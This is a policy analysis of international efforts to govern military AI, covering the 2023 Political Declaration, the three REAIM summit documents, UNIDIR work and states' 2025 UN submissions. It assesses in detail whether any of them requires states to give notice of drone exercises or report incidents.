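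Their advice to individual governments would also help with incident notices, because a ministry that can't reconstruct why its drone changed course has little to tell a neighbouring country. They recommend that armed forces keep detailed logs of AI systems' decisions, bring in technical experts to investigate accidents, and publish the findings when possible.

### Work in 2026

The next year's work gave more detail on what should happen after an accident. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarised five regional consultations that UNIDIR facilitated in 2025 ahead of a summit on responsible military AI. Each included a tabletop exercise in which participants played officials in an imaginary conflict. They first chose safeguards for AI systems they wanted to buy, among them a swarm of uncrewed surveillance craft, and then considered what to do if using such systems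 had unintended consequences, including after a malfunction.

Participants wanted governments to have a plan ready for incidents, which might include suspending the system, sending in investigators and communicating with the countries concerned, including neighbours and allies. They also thought that governments could report incidents internationally so that others could learn from them. Afina mentions no deadline for notifying neighbours, a gap also found in earlier proposals for incident notices.

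The European and North American group ran out of time and completed only the part about buying the systems. UNIDIR's exercise therefore did not collect the group's views on military notifications, even though its region has the longest experience with them.

Elsewhere in the consultations, participants mentioned hotlines and sharing incident reports, and praised the unofficial dialogue on AI between Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington. UNIDIR (2026) reported that its staff met representatives of the Tsinghua centre at the summit in February and discussed good practice in confidence-building measures for military AI.

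The UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, whose members also serve as UNIDIR's trustees, is working on confidence-building measures in 2026 and 2027. Puscas briefed it on military AI, drawing on the surveys of states. A July 2026 UN report on the Board's work lists "incident notification arrangements" and voluntary declarations among the measures states could adapt for new technologies. For AI, the Board is considering information-sharing, common testing standards, dialogues and help for states with less expertise. It expects such measures to remain non-binding in the near term. Neither list includes advance notice of exercises.

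The Board prefers to treat AI as part of larger systems of people and machines rather than as a separate weapon. This makes sense for understanding accidents, since a fault in one component can spread to others, but is less helpful for writing a notice, which has to name a particular activity.

However, the Board fears that states with little technical expertise will be unable to take part in some measures. A notice giving the dates and area of a drone exercise would suit these states better than most alternatives, because a defence ministry could send or read one without knowing how to test an AI system. The Board could still suggest such notices in its final recommendations, which are due in June 2027.

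## The 2023 Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of voluntary guidelines that the US State Department launched at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and revised that November. By March 2024, 54 countries had endorsed it, including the United States. It contains no guideline that states should announce exercises or deployments, or tell their neighbours about accidents.

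The State Department had raised higher expectations by promising, in its summary of the declaration, measures to "increase transparency, communication, and reduce risks of inadvertent conflict and escalation" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration*, 2024). Military notices serve that purpose, but most of the declaration concerns what a government does inside its own defence ministry.

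### What the clauses require

The November text has ten measures, lettered A to J, and ends with a list of commitments. The table follows the copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Clause | What an endorsing state should do | Whom it has to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, E, G | Adopt the principles, have senior officials oversee high-consequence AI, reduce unintended bias, take appropriate care and train users | Nobody |
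| B | Take steps such as legal reviews to keep its use of AI within international law | Nobody |
| F | Develop AI with methods, data and documents that can be audited | Its own defence staff |
| H, I | Give each system well-defined uses and test it throughout its life | Nobody |
| J | Build in safeguards, such as ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off | Nobody, even after a failure |
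| Commitment on publicity | Make its endorsement public and release "appropriate information" on how it implements the measures | The public |
| Commitment on discussion | Keep discussing the development and use of military AI | Other endorsers |

Measure F is the only clause that uses the word "transparent", and it means transparent to a state's own personnel. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, wrote a clause-by-clause commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They explain that the measure does not require states to let anyone outside the defence establishment examine the documents.

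Measure J comes closest to dealing with accidents. An armed force that followed it would notice when a deployed drone behaved in unintended ways and could shut it down. The force would then have much of the information needed for an incident notice, but could keep all of it secret.

The declaration's only real disclosure duty is the promise to release "appropriate information", for which it sets no deadline, form or minimum content. One government could publish its testing procedures and another could publish a paragraph repeating the principles, and both could say they had complied. Neither would have to disclose where its drones were or how it was about to use them.

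The declaration also has a very broad scope. Steene and Jenks point out that "military AI capabilities" include software for payroll, recruitment and intelligence analysis as well as weapons. That suits advice on testing, because payroll software needs testing too, but a notification duty would need a much narrower trigger.

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces the declaration to principles that the Pentagon and NATO had written for their own use of AI. Steene and Jenks trace its clause on bias to one of the Pentagon's ethical principles. The declaration therefore draws on internal military policy rather than an arms agreement such as the Vienna Document. This helps explain why it lacks notices, since an armed force writing rules for itself has little reason to mention warning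 a rival.

### Changes between February and November

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve practices in the February version. One was for states to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI. In November the drafters removed "publish" from that clause and added the promise to release appropriate information.

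The new promise could produce more information, since it covers how a state carries out all ten measures, but it is harder to enforce. Anyone could check whether a government had published its principles under the February wording, whereas the November wording lets the government decide what is appropriate to release, so outsiders can't easily show that it has released too little.

The February text's clause on documentation called for "auditable" methods and data without specifying who would audit them. The November text added transparency but limited both transparency and auditability to "relevant defense personnel".

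Two other passages disappeared altogether, one calling for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and the other for talks on applying the practices to arms exports. Neither required disclosure, although talks on exports might have led governments to reveal something about the AI systems they were selling.

The looser wording may have made the text easier to endorse. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) reports that no other country had publicly joined the February version. The paper still urged the United States to seek agreement on the missing nuclear clause.

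### Sharing good practice

The United States wanted endorsers to help each other meet the standards. A government would explain how it tests a system or trains its operators, and others could copy what worked. If this succeeded, military AI would malfunction less often and there would be fewer incidents to explain, such as a drone straying across a border because its navigation failed. Sharing these practices would not stop neighbouring states from being alarmed by a drone that works as intended.

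The declaration's endorsers held their first plenary near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported that 46 of those countries had endorsed the declaration and 14 came as observers. The Pentagon supplied much of the agenda, including a presentation on its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials.

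The delegates formed three working groups to continue until the next plenary, which they planned for 2025:

- The United States and Bahrain led a group on assurance, which covered well-defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure.
- Canada and Portugal led a group on accountability, which covered training, documentation and appropriate care.
- Austria led a group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

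No group focused on warnings or communication between rival militaries. Akin Gump and Breaking Defense do not mention any tabletop exercise or regular exchange of data. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a UN Web TV recording of a UN side event, advertises expert exchanges, shared good practice and help for states with less expertise.

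The plenary was held in private. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, told Breaking Defense that this let governments discuss the difficulties they were having. It probably made delegates franker, but countries outside the room learned nothing from what they said. Those countries could learn more from the Toolkit, because the Pentagon had put it online. A Chinese officer could read how the Pentagon wants its staff to check an AI system, but not which systems were deployed at the time.

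A more ambitious proposal appeared the day before the plenary. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) suggested that endorsers exchange the results of evaluations, which measure a model's capabilities and safety, and of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. It compared this to Cold War data exchanges and noted that Russia had continued to share information about missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine.

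The comparison is loose, because a launch notice is meant for a rival and covers a particular event, whereas a test result is meant for a partner and covers a model in general. But Shoker and colleagues make a good case that test results could support an incident notice. If a government has already disclosed a weakness, others are more likely to believe it when it blames an accident on that weakness. For example, if it had warned that its drones lose their way under heavy jamming, its neighbours might accept that a stray drone was lost.

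An enemy would learn from the same warning how to make the drones stray. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that even allies can be reluctant to share information about how a military system works, but they think test results reveal less than technical details would. They also caution that testers see only part of what a large model can do. Endorsers do not appear to have set up such an exchange.

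### Who endorsed the declaration

Endorsements came quickly once the text had changed. Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and the total reached 54 by the March plenary. Horowitz put the total at 60 in his 2026 article. According to CNAS, more than half of the endorsers in early 2024 were European, but they also included Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. Lawfare noted that the first 49 endorsers included states from all five UN regional groups.

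For notification, which states have not endorsed the declaration matters more than how many have. China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had not endorsed it before the plenary, according to The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. The Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* reported that North Korea had not joined either. At least one side in the South China Sea, around the Baltic and on the border between India and China was therefore not an endorser. A critic quoted by The Blaze called the endorsers a "hodgepodge of nations" and complained that the countries with the most worrying military AI were absent.

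Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* cites analysts who thought China stayed out because it was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. That can only be part of the explanation, because the declaration limits those options very little. China had also proposed its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and it may not have wanted to join a text that Washington had written.

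Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons criticised the declaration as too weak. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) ranked the February commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed. The campaigners objected to the lack of new legal limits on weapons, so a duty to announce drone exercises would not have satisfied them. Another objection, which appears in the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI, is that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the discussion and undermine more inclusive efforts (as summarised by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

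### The declaration since January 2025

In April 2023, CNAS (2023) warned that the declaration could "easily die on the vine" without significant American effort. According to the law and policy website Just Security, the process stopped with the change of administration in 2025, after one plenary and the creation of the working groups.

By February 2026, supporters of the declaration were looking for another forum to continue its work. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn suggested that the summits on responsible military AI take over some of the work of helping less experienced countries that was previously done under the declaration. They thought the United States was stepping back from leadership on the subject and that middle powers would have to decide whether to continue without it.

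Neither Just Security nor Horowitz and Kahn mention a formal American withdrawal, and Horowitz still counted the declaration among existing confidence-building measures in spring 2026. The promises therefore still seem to apply, but endorsers no longer have a regular meeting where they can ask each other whether they have kept them. Canada, Portugal, Bahrain and Austria could reconvene the working groups themselves, but there is no public sign that they have.

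### Whether shared practice could lead to notices

Steene and Jenks call the declaration an important first step, "but still only a first step". Its endorsers promise to refine its measures or establish additional ones that they find appropriate, so they could add advance notice of drone exercises without negotiating a new agreement. Horowitz thinks the declaration has begun to create shared norms, and mentions an autonomous incidents agreement as a further possibility.

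Some of the existing measures would also make notices more accurate. A government that has defined a drone's purpose can explain why the drone is at the border. If the government also monitors the drone for faults, it can find out sooner whether an unexpected turn was deliberate.

European states moved from modest promises to strict ones between 1975 and 1990. They started from the Helsinki Final Act, which both Cold War blocs had accepted and which set a threshold and a notice period that later negotiators could tighten. The Political Declaration contains neither, and the rivals who would most need the notices have not joined, so the European precedent gives only weak support for optimism about the Declaration.

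Even perfect compliance would leave a large gap. If two hostile neighbours both endorsed the declaration and carried out every measure, each would know that the other tested its drones and trained the operators. But if a group of those drones flew towards the border, the officers on the other side would still not know whether they were watching an exercise or an attack. They might be quicker to assume the worst, since a well-tested drone is less likely to have strayed by accident.

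The record so far fits this more pessimistic view. Endorsers spent their only plenary on testing, training and oversight, and the process stopped before they agreed on any additional measures. A small group of them could still try exchanging notices. Notices between rivals are more likely to come through a channel both sides already belong to, such as the one for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

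## The REAIM summits and their three outcome documents

The Netherlands organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The United States launched its declaration there, and the summit also produced its own document. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Seoul hosted the second summit in September 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, hosted the third in February 2026.

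Each summit ended with a voluntary document for governments to endorse. None of the three provides for advance notice of exercises or deployments. The 2023 document does not mention confidence-building. The 2026 document lists several confidence-building measures but has the fewest endorsers.

### What states would share

The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) promotes states exchanging good practices and lessons to better understand each other's "national frameworks and policies". It also states a need to exchange lessons on reducing risks. The introduction mentions the risk of unintended escalation, but none of the 25 points that follow proposes a way for rival armed forces to reduce it.

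The Call to Action sets limits on sharing only for companies, which should bear in mind national security and commercial secrets. It sets none for states, probably because the information they would exchange was too general to need them.

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) went slightly further. It listed miscalculation and escalation among the risks of military AI and encouraged states to develop "trust and confidence building measures and appropriate risk reduction measures". The Blueprint did not name any confidence-building measures, although Reuters reported at the time that it laid out how states could take them. It mentioned "exercises", alongside training programmes and testing, as a way for states to use AI responsibly, but did not suggest that states announce them.

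Pathways to Action, the 2026 document, is the first of the three to list measures. In paragraph 23, it invites states to take voluntary measures against misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation, which the Vienna Document's notices are also meant to prevent.

| Document | What states would share | With whom | Conditions | Confidence-building measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | Good practice, national policies, lessons on reducing risk | Other states, with wider exchanges that include companies and researchers | None stated for states | None |
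| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Good practice and lessons learned | Other states, with other groups invited to take part | None stated | Encouraged, but none named |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Policies, oversight arrangements, methods for legal reviews and risk assessments | Not specified | Voluntary, "as appropriate" and "where consistent with national security" | Information-sharing, seminars and tabletop exercises, visits, crisis communication |

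The 2026 Pathways let a government decline to share information on several grounds. It chooses whether to take part and whether doing so is appropriate. If it takes part, it has to share only "appropriate information" about matters such as its oversight arrangements, and only "where consistent with national security". The Vienna Document also protects secrets, but it fixes the contents of a notice in advance, so a government decides once, when it accepts the format, what it is willing to reveal. Under the Pathways it can decide again each time, so a neighbour that receives nothing cannot tell whether the government had a good reason.

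The text also does not specify a recipient, so a government could publish its policy on a website, send it to three allies or brief a rival, and any of these would count as sharing.

The wording gets weaker as the measures become more useful to a worried neighbour. States would share their policies, encourage seminars and tabletop exercises, explore opportunities for visits, and only consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Visits would be to facilities or centres of excellence, so a foreign officer might see where a drone's software was tested but not the unit that flies it. If a drone crossed a border, an agreed way to contact the other side would be more useful than the other three measures together.

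Two further provisions could support an incident notice. REAIM encourages each state to name a national focal point for responsible AI, and mentions contact directories as a way to help countries with less expertise. But the suggested focal point is someone like a chief responsible AI officer, who coordinates policy. That person may know how the ministry tests its drones without knowing where they are at a given moment.

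The Pathways also recommend incident reporting as part of the records that armed forces keep on their AI systems. This is a domestic measure, so the reports would go to a country's own officials.

### The Global Commission's proposals

More ambitious ideas were available when diplomats wrote the 2026 text. The Dutch government had launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), with members from several regions, at the first summit. The commission published its findings in *Responsible by Design* in September 2025.

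GC REAIM's most relevant recommendation is a legally binding "AI Incidents Agreement" to prevent accidents and unintended escalation. Horowitz, a commissioner who helped draft the report, and Scharre had suggested something similar in 2021, but they did not think it had to be legally binding. The proposed agreement would include "degrees of transparency on AI during peacetime". GC REAIM does not say what states would disclose, when or to whom, so negotiators would have to settle almost all the details a notification duty needs.

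The commission again uses the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as its model, crediting it with dramatically reducing the risk of unintended clashes between American and Soviet forces at sea. Horowitz's own assessment the following year was more modest. The commission praises the agreement's rules of the road but doesn't mention its requirement to give notice of dangerous actions.

GC REAIM also recommends an incident repository, which a network of experts could maintain. The network would define categories of incident centrally, addressing a problem that Shoker and colleagues' workshop left open. If countries all used the same definition of a "near-miss", experts could compare their reports. But the commission sets no deadline for reporting and does not say whether governments would have to contribute.

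A third proposal is a database of military AI capabilities. Its entries would cover a system's intended uses, known risks, programming techniques and testing. For weapons, they could also describe tactical deployment and internal components "such as code and algorithmic function". This is far more intrusive than Egel's register of autonomous weapons, and Miotto doubted that states would open up their software at all. The commission calls its list a starting point but does not say who could read the entries. They would include the information that states guard most closely and reveal much more than a notice giving a date and an area.

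GC REAIM discusses notifications as something AI might help with, suggesting that AI tools could provide timely notifications about activities between states and translate messages. Faster translation could save minutes during an incident, but only if someone had already decided to send a message.

None of the commission's recommendations includes advance notice. This is surprising because the commission knew UNIDIR's 2025 road map, which had recommended it. The commission cites the road map in support of the incidents agreement, and Persi Paoli and Afina, who co-wrote the road map, sat on the commission's expert advisory group.

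### What the 2026 document took up

The Pathways "take note" of the commission's report, a phrase that does not commit endorsers to any of it. They highlight its general themes, such as building responsibility into a system from the start, but omit most of its proposals for sharing information between countries.

| Commission's proposal | What other states would learn | In the 2026 document? |
|---|---|---|
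| Internal incident reporting | Nothing directly | Yes |
| Published national strategies and testing standards | How a state intends to use and test AI | Partly, as voluntary sharing of policies |
| Crisis simulations and exchanges of good practice | How others might handle an incident | Yes, as tabletop exercises and exchanges |
| Incident repository | What has gone wrong elsewhere | No |
| Capabilities database | What systems do, how they work and their risks | No |
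| Self-assessment with peer review | How prepared other armed forces are | No |
| AI Incidents Agreement | Open | No, though states may consider crisis communication |

The drafters probably did not overlook these ideas, since the foreign and defence ministries of Spain, the Netherlands and South Korea had commented on the commission's work before publication. They more likely left the ideas out because they expected governments to refuse them, or because the governments consulted on the text did refuse them.

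*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, reaches a similar view from the commission's five core recommendations. The two that survived were to follow ethics and international law and to keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. The three that did not were for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and the expert network. RSIS thinks states were wary of paying for new bodies, which would also explain why the incident repository did not survive, since the network was supposed to run it.

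The 2024 Blueprint stressed human control over nuclear decisions. The 2026 text dropped that wording, though it was non-binding and so a much smaller commitment than a binding agreement would be. The commentary attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states' dislike of conditions on their arsenals, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States endorsed the Blueprint with the wording in it.

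### How many governments endorsed them

Sources differ on how many countries endorsed the first summit's Call to Action. Hoekstra (2023) said more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. A month later, GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) put the number at 57, and the Global Commission later gave 58. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reported 61 supporters of the Blueprint two days after the 2024 summit, and the commission counted 63 a year later.

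Only 35 of the 85 countries attending the A Coruña summit had signed the declaration when the summit closed on 5 February 2026, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). The total had reached 40 when RSIS published its commentary on 26 February. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' undated list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), names 45.

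Some governments that didn't sign on the day may have needed approval from home, so the closing figure exaggerates the fall in support. Even with the later signatures, the total of 45 is well below that for either earlier document.

Spain's list also shows that few potential adversaries have accepted the same text. It includes Ukraine but not Russia, Pakistan but not India, the Philippines but not China, and South Korea but not North Korea. Finland and Norway endorsed the document, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which also border Russia, are not on the list.

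Greece and Turkey are an exception, since both endorsed it despite their long disputes over the Aegean. They could use it as a reason to discuss a communication line for reporting stray drones. But neither government has promised to tell the other if, for example, a Turkish drone turns towards a Greek island.

### Why the United States and China stayed out

The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 documents. China endorsed only the first, and even then it recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Neither country endorsed the Pathways.

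Neither government's reasons are clear. Waldersee's report contains no official explanation from Washington or Beijing, and delegates mostly explained why other countries hesitated. Several said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland, along with disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. These tensions may help explain the American refusal, but they do little to explain China's refusal, which is consistent with its earlier preference for the UN.

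The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. His description fits the clauses on testing and risk assessment, which might delay a new weapon. It fits the information-sharing clause less well, because a government could endorse that clause without disclosing anything.

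Afina, who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some countries were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. This is discouraging for supporters of a notification duty, which would have to be more concrete still. But the document has 28 paragraphs, and delegates did not say publicly which ones they objected to. A government might oppose the passages on human judgement but accept crisis communication.

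Seven months after declining a text that only asked states to consider crisis communication, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They may find such an arrangement easier to accept when they negotiate it with each other than as part of a package from a summit of 85 countries.

### Whether there will be a fourth summit

The Pathways call on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to continue the work, and the Global Commission wanted a meeting every year. But the A Coruña summit ended with no indication of another in 2027, according to an RSIS commentary. That summit, the third, had been delayed from the second half of 2025, and in the commentary's view some momentum was lost as a result.

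Some observers blamed competition from the UN, where military AI has been on the General Assembly's agenda since 2024. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, also sponsored the UN resolutions. Their sponsorship shows that they wanted the two efforts to support each other. A small foreign ministry might still decide that it can follow only one of them, a concern delegates had raised at UNIDIR's workshop in 2024.

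The question has since become more pressing. In February, UNIDIR described the summits as at an "inflection point" while UN work was growing. In July, *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reported that UN discussions of the subject had gained a new forum.

RSIS suggests that a fourth summit should stop producing documents and work on practical ways to limit military AI. A trial of advance notices would suit that purpose. The Pathways already describe REAIM as a place to test practical ideas, and they encourage tabletop exercises. A host could ask a few neighbouring endorsers to fill in a one-page notice for an imaginary drone exercise, then see whether the officers receiving it could tell the exercise from an attack.

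## What governments have proposed and refused at the United Nations

Governments discuss military AI at the United Nations in two forums. In Geneva, a group of governmental experts deals with lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In New York, the General Assembly has dealt with other military uses of AI since December 2024, and it can pass resolutions by majority vote.

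Neither track has produced a duty to announce exercises or deployments, and few governments seem to want one. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) contains the views on military AI that 31 states sent the Secretary-General that year. At least 28 of those states did not ask for advance notice of anything or for a system for reporting accidents to other states.

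### What confidence-building is for

States at the Geneva talks have long disagreed over whether to negotiate a treaty, and confidence-building has become part of that dispute. Pakistan, the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing countries) and a group of ten states that drew up a road map towards a new protocol say that confidence-building cannot replace binding rules. The United Kingdom, Türkiye and Russia see a role for it in its own right.

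In its 2025 reply, Mexico warned that the word "responsible" should not imply acceptance of autonomous military systems while there are no clear international rules. A notification duty could raise the same worry among supporters of a treaty. If states agreed to announce patrols by autonomous weapons three days ahead, a government could later argue that they had accepted the patrols as lawful.

Governments could adopt both notices and a treaty. Egypt wants to prohibit weapons that work without human control and regulate the rest, and Italy favours a similar division based on whether a weapon can comply with the laws of war. Armed forces would keep some autonomous weapons under either plan, and the regulations could include a rule on announcing their use, though neither government suggested this.

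Russia sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions on AI-based weapons, so it can support exchanging information without treating it as a step towards a ban. In 2019 the convention's members agreed on eleven guiding principles, which cover matters such as human responsibility, legal reviews and protection against hacking. Russia proposed that states tell each other how they carry out these principles at home, "as a way of building confidence and enhancing transparency".

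A Finnish officer could learn from such an exchange how Russia reviews new weapons, but not that Russian drones would fly near the border next week. The principles do not require states to announce deployments, and Russia suggested no form or deadline for the exchange.

Another part of Russia's reply lists methods of controlling AI-based weapons, including limits on how long they operate, where, and on what scale. These limits are closer to what a notice would contain. A commander who sets them before a flight already knows the dates, the area and roughly how many craft will take part, and could send that information to a neighbour with little extra work. However, Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control, and it did not propose telling other states about the limits.

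Russia also called talks on "rules of conduct" for AI-based weapons premature, which leaves little room for the kind of agreement that Horowitz and Scharre had in mind. It added that highly automated systems already in service should not form a special category requiring urgent restrictions. If negotiators applied the same reasoning to notices, a government could leave out most of the systems its neighbours can see today.

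### What states asked for in 2025

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, on 24 December 2024. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The states that replied by the deadline of 11 April 2025 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, but not the United States.

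The split between the New York discussion and the Geneva talks complicates notification, because one exercise might combine unarmed surveillance drones, which belong to the former, with armed drones that choose their own targets, which belong to the latter. Neighbouring states would want one notice covering the whole exercise. Mexico and Egypt both objected to leaving autonomous weapons out of the wider discussion, though for reasons unrelated to notification.

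In their replies, governments recognised the danger that notices are supposed to reduce. Several said that AI could cause misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation, either because operations move too fast or because a system fails. The Netherlands said that an AI system analysing an opponent's movements could also misjudge the opponent's intentions.

If an air force's software labelled thirty approaching drones as an attack formation, an officer who had received advance notice of an exercise would have a reason to doubt the label. The officer might still trust the software over the notice. Pakistan and several other states worried about such excessive trust in machines, which notices alone would not prevent.

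When governments turned to remedies, they mostly asked for exchanges of general information:

| Government | What states would share | With whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Good practice and lessons learned | Other states, through exchanges and consultations; no timing |
| Indonesia | National policies and strategies, lessons learned, and military AI capabilities "where appropriate" | Partly across borders, industries and sectors; no timing |
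| Japan | Good practice and lessons learned | Other countries; no timing |
| Norway | National strategies and policy documents | The public; no timing |
| Pakistan | Information on military AI capabilities and risks | A UN catalogue, with regular reports |
| Russia | How states carry out the 2019 principles | Recipients not specified; no timing |
| South Korea | Information, good practice and lessons learned | Other states; no timing |

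Japan's own policy on military AI shows how publication can inform other governments of a country's priorities. The policy, which its defence ministry published in July 2024, names seven fields in which the ministry would concentrate on using AI, including uncrewed craft and target detection.

Indonesia proposed sharing "AI capabilities" but added the condition "where appropriate", so the proposal sounds more ambitious but lets each government decide how much to reveal. The proposal is also slightly ambiguous, because elsewhere in its reply Indonesia asked richer countries to share the technology itself. Here it probably meant information about capabilities, since it listed the proposal as a form of transparency.

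Israel mentioned deployments more directly than most governments. It wanted states to continue discussing "how military AI capabilities are deployed and used", wording that follows the US-led Political Declaration, which Israel had recently endorsed. Such a discussion could take place years after a deployment.

### Pakistan's catalogue and register

Of the proposals in the table, only Pakistan's included a standing arrangement for disclosure. Pakistan wanted the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly, to make the Secretary-General's reports on military AI regular. The UN would also keep a catalogue of military AI capabilities and their risks, based on information that governments volunteered. A working group might later negotiate something more permanent, such as a UN register of military uses of AI, but Pakistan preferred to rely on existing forums for now.

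The General Assembly could create such a register without every country's agreement, as it did with the UN Register of Conventional Arms. Governments report to that register by counting weapons such as tanks and warships, but Pakistan did not specify what an entry on AI would contain. A country might list a single program that its whole air force uses, or the hundreds of drones that run it.

Even a full register would not give India advance notice of Pakistani drones taking off near the border. In its reply, India described a national framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy, with transparency as one of five principles, and asked that any international rules respect national jurisdiction. It did not propose any exchange of information between armed forces.

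Pakistan also suggested that the UN Disarmament Commission, in which every member state can take part, write guidelines on global and regional confidence- and security-building measures for military AI. This suggestion has received less attention in the debate than it deserves. The Commission wrote guidelines on confidence-building measures in 1988, and in 2017 it recommended advance notice of major military manoeuvres.

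Extending that recommendation to exercises with autonomous systems would be a fairly small step. Russia also welcomed a discussion of military AI in the Commission, so at least two governments that disagree about a treaty support using the forum. However, Pakistan mentioned unspecified technical and operational measures to reduce risk as possible contents of the guidelines, but not advance notice.

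### A possible threshold

Several replies would help decide which uses of AI are important enough to report, a question most notification proposals leave open. Egypt wants talks to focus on systems that enable the use of force or make it more likely. It puts command and target selection ahead of logistics and reconnaissance, and offensive uses ahead of defensive ones. China recommends sorting military AI into tiers and categories, and El Salvador wants stricter rules for riskier functions.

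A notification duty could use Egypt's order of priorities and leave out software that schedules supply trucks. Egypt's low ranking of reconnaissance is less suitable, because an unarmed surveillance drone that strays across a border can still start a crisis, and the officers who see it on radar may not know it is unarmed. Governments would also argue over the line between offence and defence, because they usually describe their own patrols as defensive.

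### Objections: secrecy, duplication and oversight

None of the 28 governments rejected an exchange of information about military AI on grounds of secrecy, though researchers generally expect secrecy to be the main obstacle. This is probably because no one asked them to reveal much. A government can publish a strategy or discuss good practice without revealing where its forces are. Governments might have responded very differently to a request for the dates and flight areas of autonomous patrols.

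In their replies, Finland wanted more attention to protecting confidential information, and Italy recalled that the defence ministers of the Group of Seven had stressed keeping hostile actors away from military research. Neither was responding to a proposal for notices, but their replies suggest that governments would be more reluctant to disclose in a notice how a system works than when and where it will fly.

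Governments disagreed more openly about duplication. Russia considered the Geneva experts' group the best forum for military AI and opposed moving the subject elsewhere or setting up additional bodies. It criticised the REAIM summits as unrepresentative and did not want forums to repeat each other's discussions. Egypt also feared competing processes, but it wanted a single new UN process, partly because the Geneva group does not include every country and its mandate is too narrow.

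This dispute about forums allows a government to reject proposals for notices without explaining what is wrong with them. It can argue in New York that the idea belongs in Geneva, then argue in Geneva that the convention deals with the humanitarian effects of weapons.

Egypt also warned against "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms". It was defending the right of states to acquire AI, so it was more likely objecting to inspections and export controls than to notifications between neighbouring states. But the objection would probably also apply to a notification system that sent foreign officers to examine software.

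Austria raised the possibility that AI could make agreements easier to check. Programs that analyse satellite images can pick out tanks, troop movements and exercises, which would make violations harder to hide. They would help a government confirm that an announced exercise was taking place where its neighbour had said, or spot an unannounced one. But satellite images would not show how autonomous any drones involved were.

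### The Secretary-General's summary and the 2026 exchanges

The Secretary-General's report listed eleven priorities that states had suggested for future talks, including "considering transparency and confidence-building measures". It did not list advance notice separately, which is unsurprising given the replies.

UNIDIR's submission was more specific, because it repeated the call for notification regimes from the road map by Persi Paoli and colleagues. But the Secretary-General summarised only states' views in the main part of his report and put those of institutes, companies and campaigners in an annex, so the proposal does not appear in the summary.

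In his conclusions, the Secretary-General encouraged states to develop transparency measures regionally because he considered regional organisations especially well equipped to design and carry them out. Some have started with broad commitments. In October 2024, defence ministers of the Americas recommended ways to strengthen mutual trust. In February 2025, the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations promised to exchange information and good practice on military AI, according to Singapore's reply. Neither commitment, as the replies describe it, includes notice of exercises.

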